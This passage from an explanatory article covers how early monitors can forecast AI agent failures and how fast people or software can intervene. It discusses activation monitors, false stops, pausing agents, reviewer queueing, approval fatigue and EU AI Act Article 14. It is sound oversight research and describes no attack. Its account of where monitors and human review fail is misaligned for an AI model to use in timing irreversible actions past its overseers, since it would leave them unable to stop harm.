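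De Negri and colleagues instead fixed how often a monitor could raise false alarms, then measured when its alarms came relative to the first repetition. Their monitors read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. For two of the three models, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens (words or parts of words) before the repetition began, or about 3 to 5 seconds at an assumed 50 tokens per second. For the third, it came after the repetition began. A program could stop a model within 3 to 5 seconds, but a person reading along probably couldn't.

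### How early an agent's failure shows

Agents can recover from a bad start, which makes early forecasts harder. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five language models researched difficult questions, mostly through long web searches, and reported their confidence at each step. Their final confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty scored above 0.60 on average, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through.

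The likely reason is that the agents kept changing direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one change, with an average of 8.5 per run. Low confidence in a line of search is a weak predictor of whether the final answer will be right if the agent is about to abandon that line. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and then starting again if its final confidence is low. That is sensible for a research question, where a wrong answer does no harm until someone uses it. But an agent that can move money can do harm before the run ends, so checking its confidence at the end is too late.

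Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, found much earlier signs of failure. They tested small models on a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop. In most tests, the models' internal activations predicted failure from the first round. A monitor that used only visible behaviour was barely better than chance at that stage.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Li and colleagues didn't examine internal activations, and their tasks usually took longer. A first-round forecast may also partly reflect how hard the task is rather than any particular mistake. The difference matters to a company that rents a model over the internet, because it usually can't see the model's activations.

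Ruan and colleagues wanted to cut computing costs by stopping runs that were likely to fail. In their best case, they avoided generating 60% of the text while letting about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded continue. The other 10% or so were stopped by mistake, and each of these false interventions lost a result that the agent could try for again.

False stops add up when a monitor checks often. If each of six checks wrongly stops a different 2% of good runs, together they stop 12%. Showing that a monitor rarely stops good runs also takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that it lets at least 99% of them finish, a designer needs about 299 good runs without a single false stop.

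### When a pause is enough

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies the ways people control agents, and only one of its categories, approval while the agent is running, halts the agent until a person decides. If the monitor pauses the agent automatically, the timing margin doesn't have to include human response time. The forecast only has to come early enough for the software to stop before the irreversible action.

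The pause itself is an override, but usually a minor one. Suppose a needless pause takes five minutes of someone's time and a data leak takes 100 hours of work to fix. If pausing always prevents the leak and doing nothing never does, pausing saves time overall if more than about one alarm in 1,200 is correct. But at that rate, someone would have to read about 1,200 alarms to find one leak.

Pausing the agent also doesn't recall an email it has already sent, and a job it started on another computer may keep running. If the agent stops halfway through changing a database, the service that uses the database may not work until someone finishes or reverses the change. In these cases the pause has to come before the first step of the sequence, so the monitor must forecast further ahead.

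Human reaction time becomes a problem again when an agent faces a deadline. An agent trying to keep an overloaded service running may have only the 15 minutes that Riganelli and colleagues measured. Waiting for approval uses up that time, so doing nothing is also risky.

Designers can sometimes delay the point of no return instead of trying to forecast further ahead. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who work with agents, recommends saved checkpoints and a way to undo both code changes and other actions, so that people don't have to catch every problem before approving an action. Similarly, an email program that holds outgoing messages for ten minutes would give people time to stop a leak.

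### The reviewer's queue

When many agents share one reviewer, most of the response time can be waiting. Suppose a reviewer clears 20 alerts an hour, or one every 3 minutes on average, and receives 18 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, alerts arrive at random and the time needed for each one also varies at random. The mean response time is then

1/(alerts cleared per hour − alerts received per hour) = 1/(20 − 18) = 0.5 hours

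The average alert waits 27 minutes before the reviewer spends 3 minutes on it. The last column is based on the reviewer taking the alerts in order.

| Alerts received per hour | Mean response time | Alerts that take more than 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 min | 8% |
| 15 | 12 min | 29% |
| 18 | 30 min | 61% |
| 19 | 60 min | 78% |
| 20 or more | Keeps growing | – |

False alarms delay the response to real ones. If one reviewer receives 18 alerts an hour, 8 of them false, and the mean response time is 30 minutes, a better monitor that removes the false alerts would cut that time to 6 minutes. Keeping all 18 alerts but adding a second, equally fast reviewer to the same queue would cut it to just under 4 minutes.

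If every alert pauses an agent, an average of nine agents are idle at 18 alerts an hour. The real delay would be somewhat shorter than the model predicts, because paused agents don't raise new alerts. With only a few agents, the queue can't grow without limit.

An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, at once and checks on them when needed. The median stretch of work by Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic data quoted in the AI newsletter Latent Space. Someone who checks every five minutes will find many stretches already finished, so a warning a few steps before a failure would help only if it also interrupted that person or paused the agent.

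### What people do with approval requests

The best available measurements of how people respond to agents come from code review, where the reviewer isn't in a hurry. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compares people's early reviews of agent-written code with their later ones. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and reviewers approved more of the code. The study suggests that a growing backlog, or a decision to leave routine work until later, may explain the delay, so reviewers weren't necessarily reading more slowly.

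A backlog could easily do that. In the queueing example, an increase from 18 to about 19.4 alerts an hour would lengthen the mean response time by the same factor, even if the reviewer worked at the same speed.

Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

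Reviewers who approve 97% of requests aren't necessarily careless. If only one request in a hundred is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects three in a hundred could be catching every dangerous one. To find out, researchers have to insert requests known to be dangerous and count how many of them reviewers reject. Anthropic reports that its automatic review matched or outperformed people on every measure it tested, but Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

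In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, most developers found it demanding to supervise agents even when their overall workload fell. Those who watched the agent's output and interrupted when necessary read its approval requests less closely. Few people seem to combine the timely reactions that interrupting requires with the careful reading that approval requires.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires that people be able to intervene in high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't specify how quickly. Once the Act's duties for such systems apply, people must be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar control that halts it in a safe state. The system's design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much.

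Article 14 sets no maximum response time and doesn't mention a timing margin. It would be hard to call oversight "effective" if nobody could reach the stop button before the harm occurred, even though such a button might seem to meet the requirement. The words "in a safe state" rule out a design that freezes an agent in the middle of a database change if doing so leaves the service broken.

### What has to match before a result transfers

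A timing result from the laboratory applies to another system only if that system's failures develop in a similar way. Errors in the balancing rig double every 0.21 seconds, but a stuck guidewire may get no worse for a minute. A software agent can go from low risk to irreversible harm in a single action, even if its earlier steps were slow.

The response time has to be measured in people doing the actual job. A 400 ms joystick movement doesn't predict how long a doctor needs to study an X-ray, or how long an engineer with eight other alerts waiting will take to respond. The measurement should include the slowest responses and the time alerts spend in the queue.

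The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common failures are. More than half of Dhodapkar and Pishori's test runs ended in a violation, so 90% of their monitor's alarms were correct. If one run in a hundred ended in a violation, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct, assuming the same detection and false-alarm rates. Those rates can change too, as they apparently did when Robertshaw and colleagues moved from simulation to printed veins, so a designer has to measure them again on the real system.

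The new system must offer an action as effective as the one tested. For instance, the share of preventable crashes in the balancing rig applies only to that joystick. With the same forecast, a robot that can stop safely or an agent that can undo its last ten steps may prevent far more harm, but an agent that has already sent an email can't prevent any harm the email causes.

Finally, a needless intervention has to do about the same amount of harm in each setting. Moving work off a healthy GPU wastes some labour and pausing a programming agent wastes a few minutes, but pulling back a guidewire for no reason could injure a vein. A threshold that suits the first two could do serious harm in the third, even if all three monitors were equally accurate and gave the same amount of warning.
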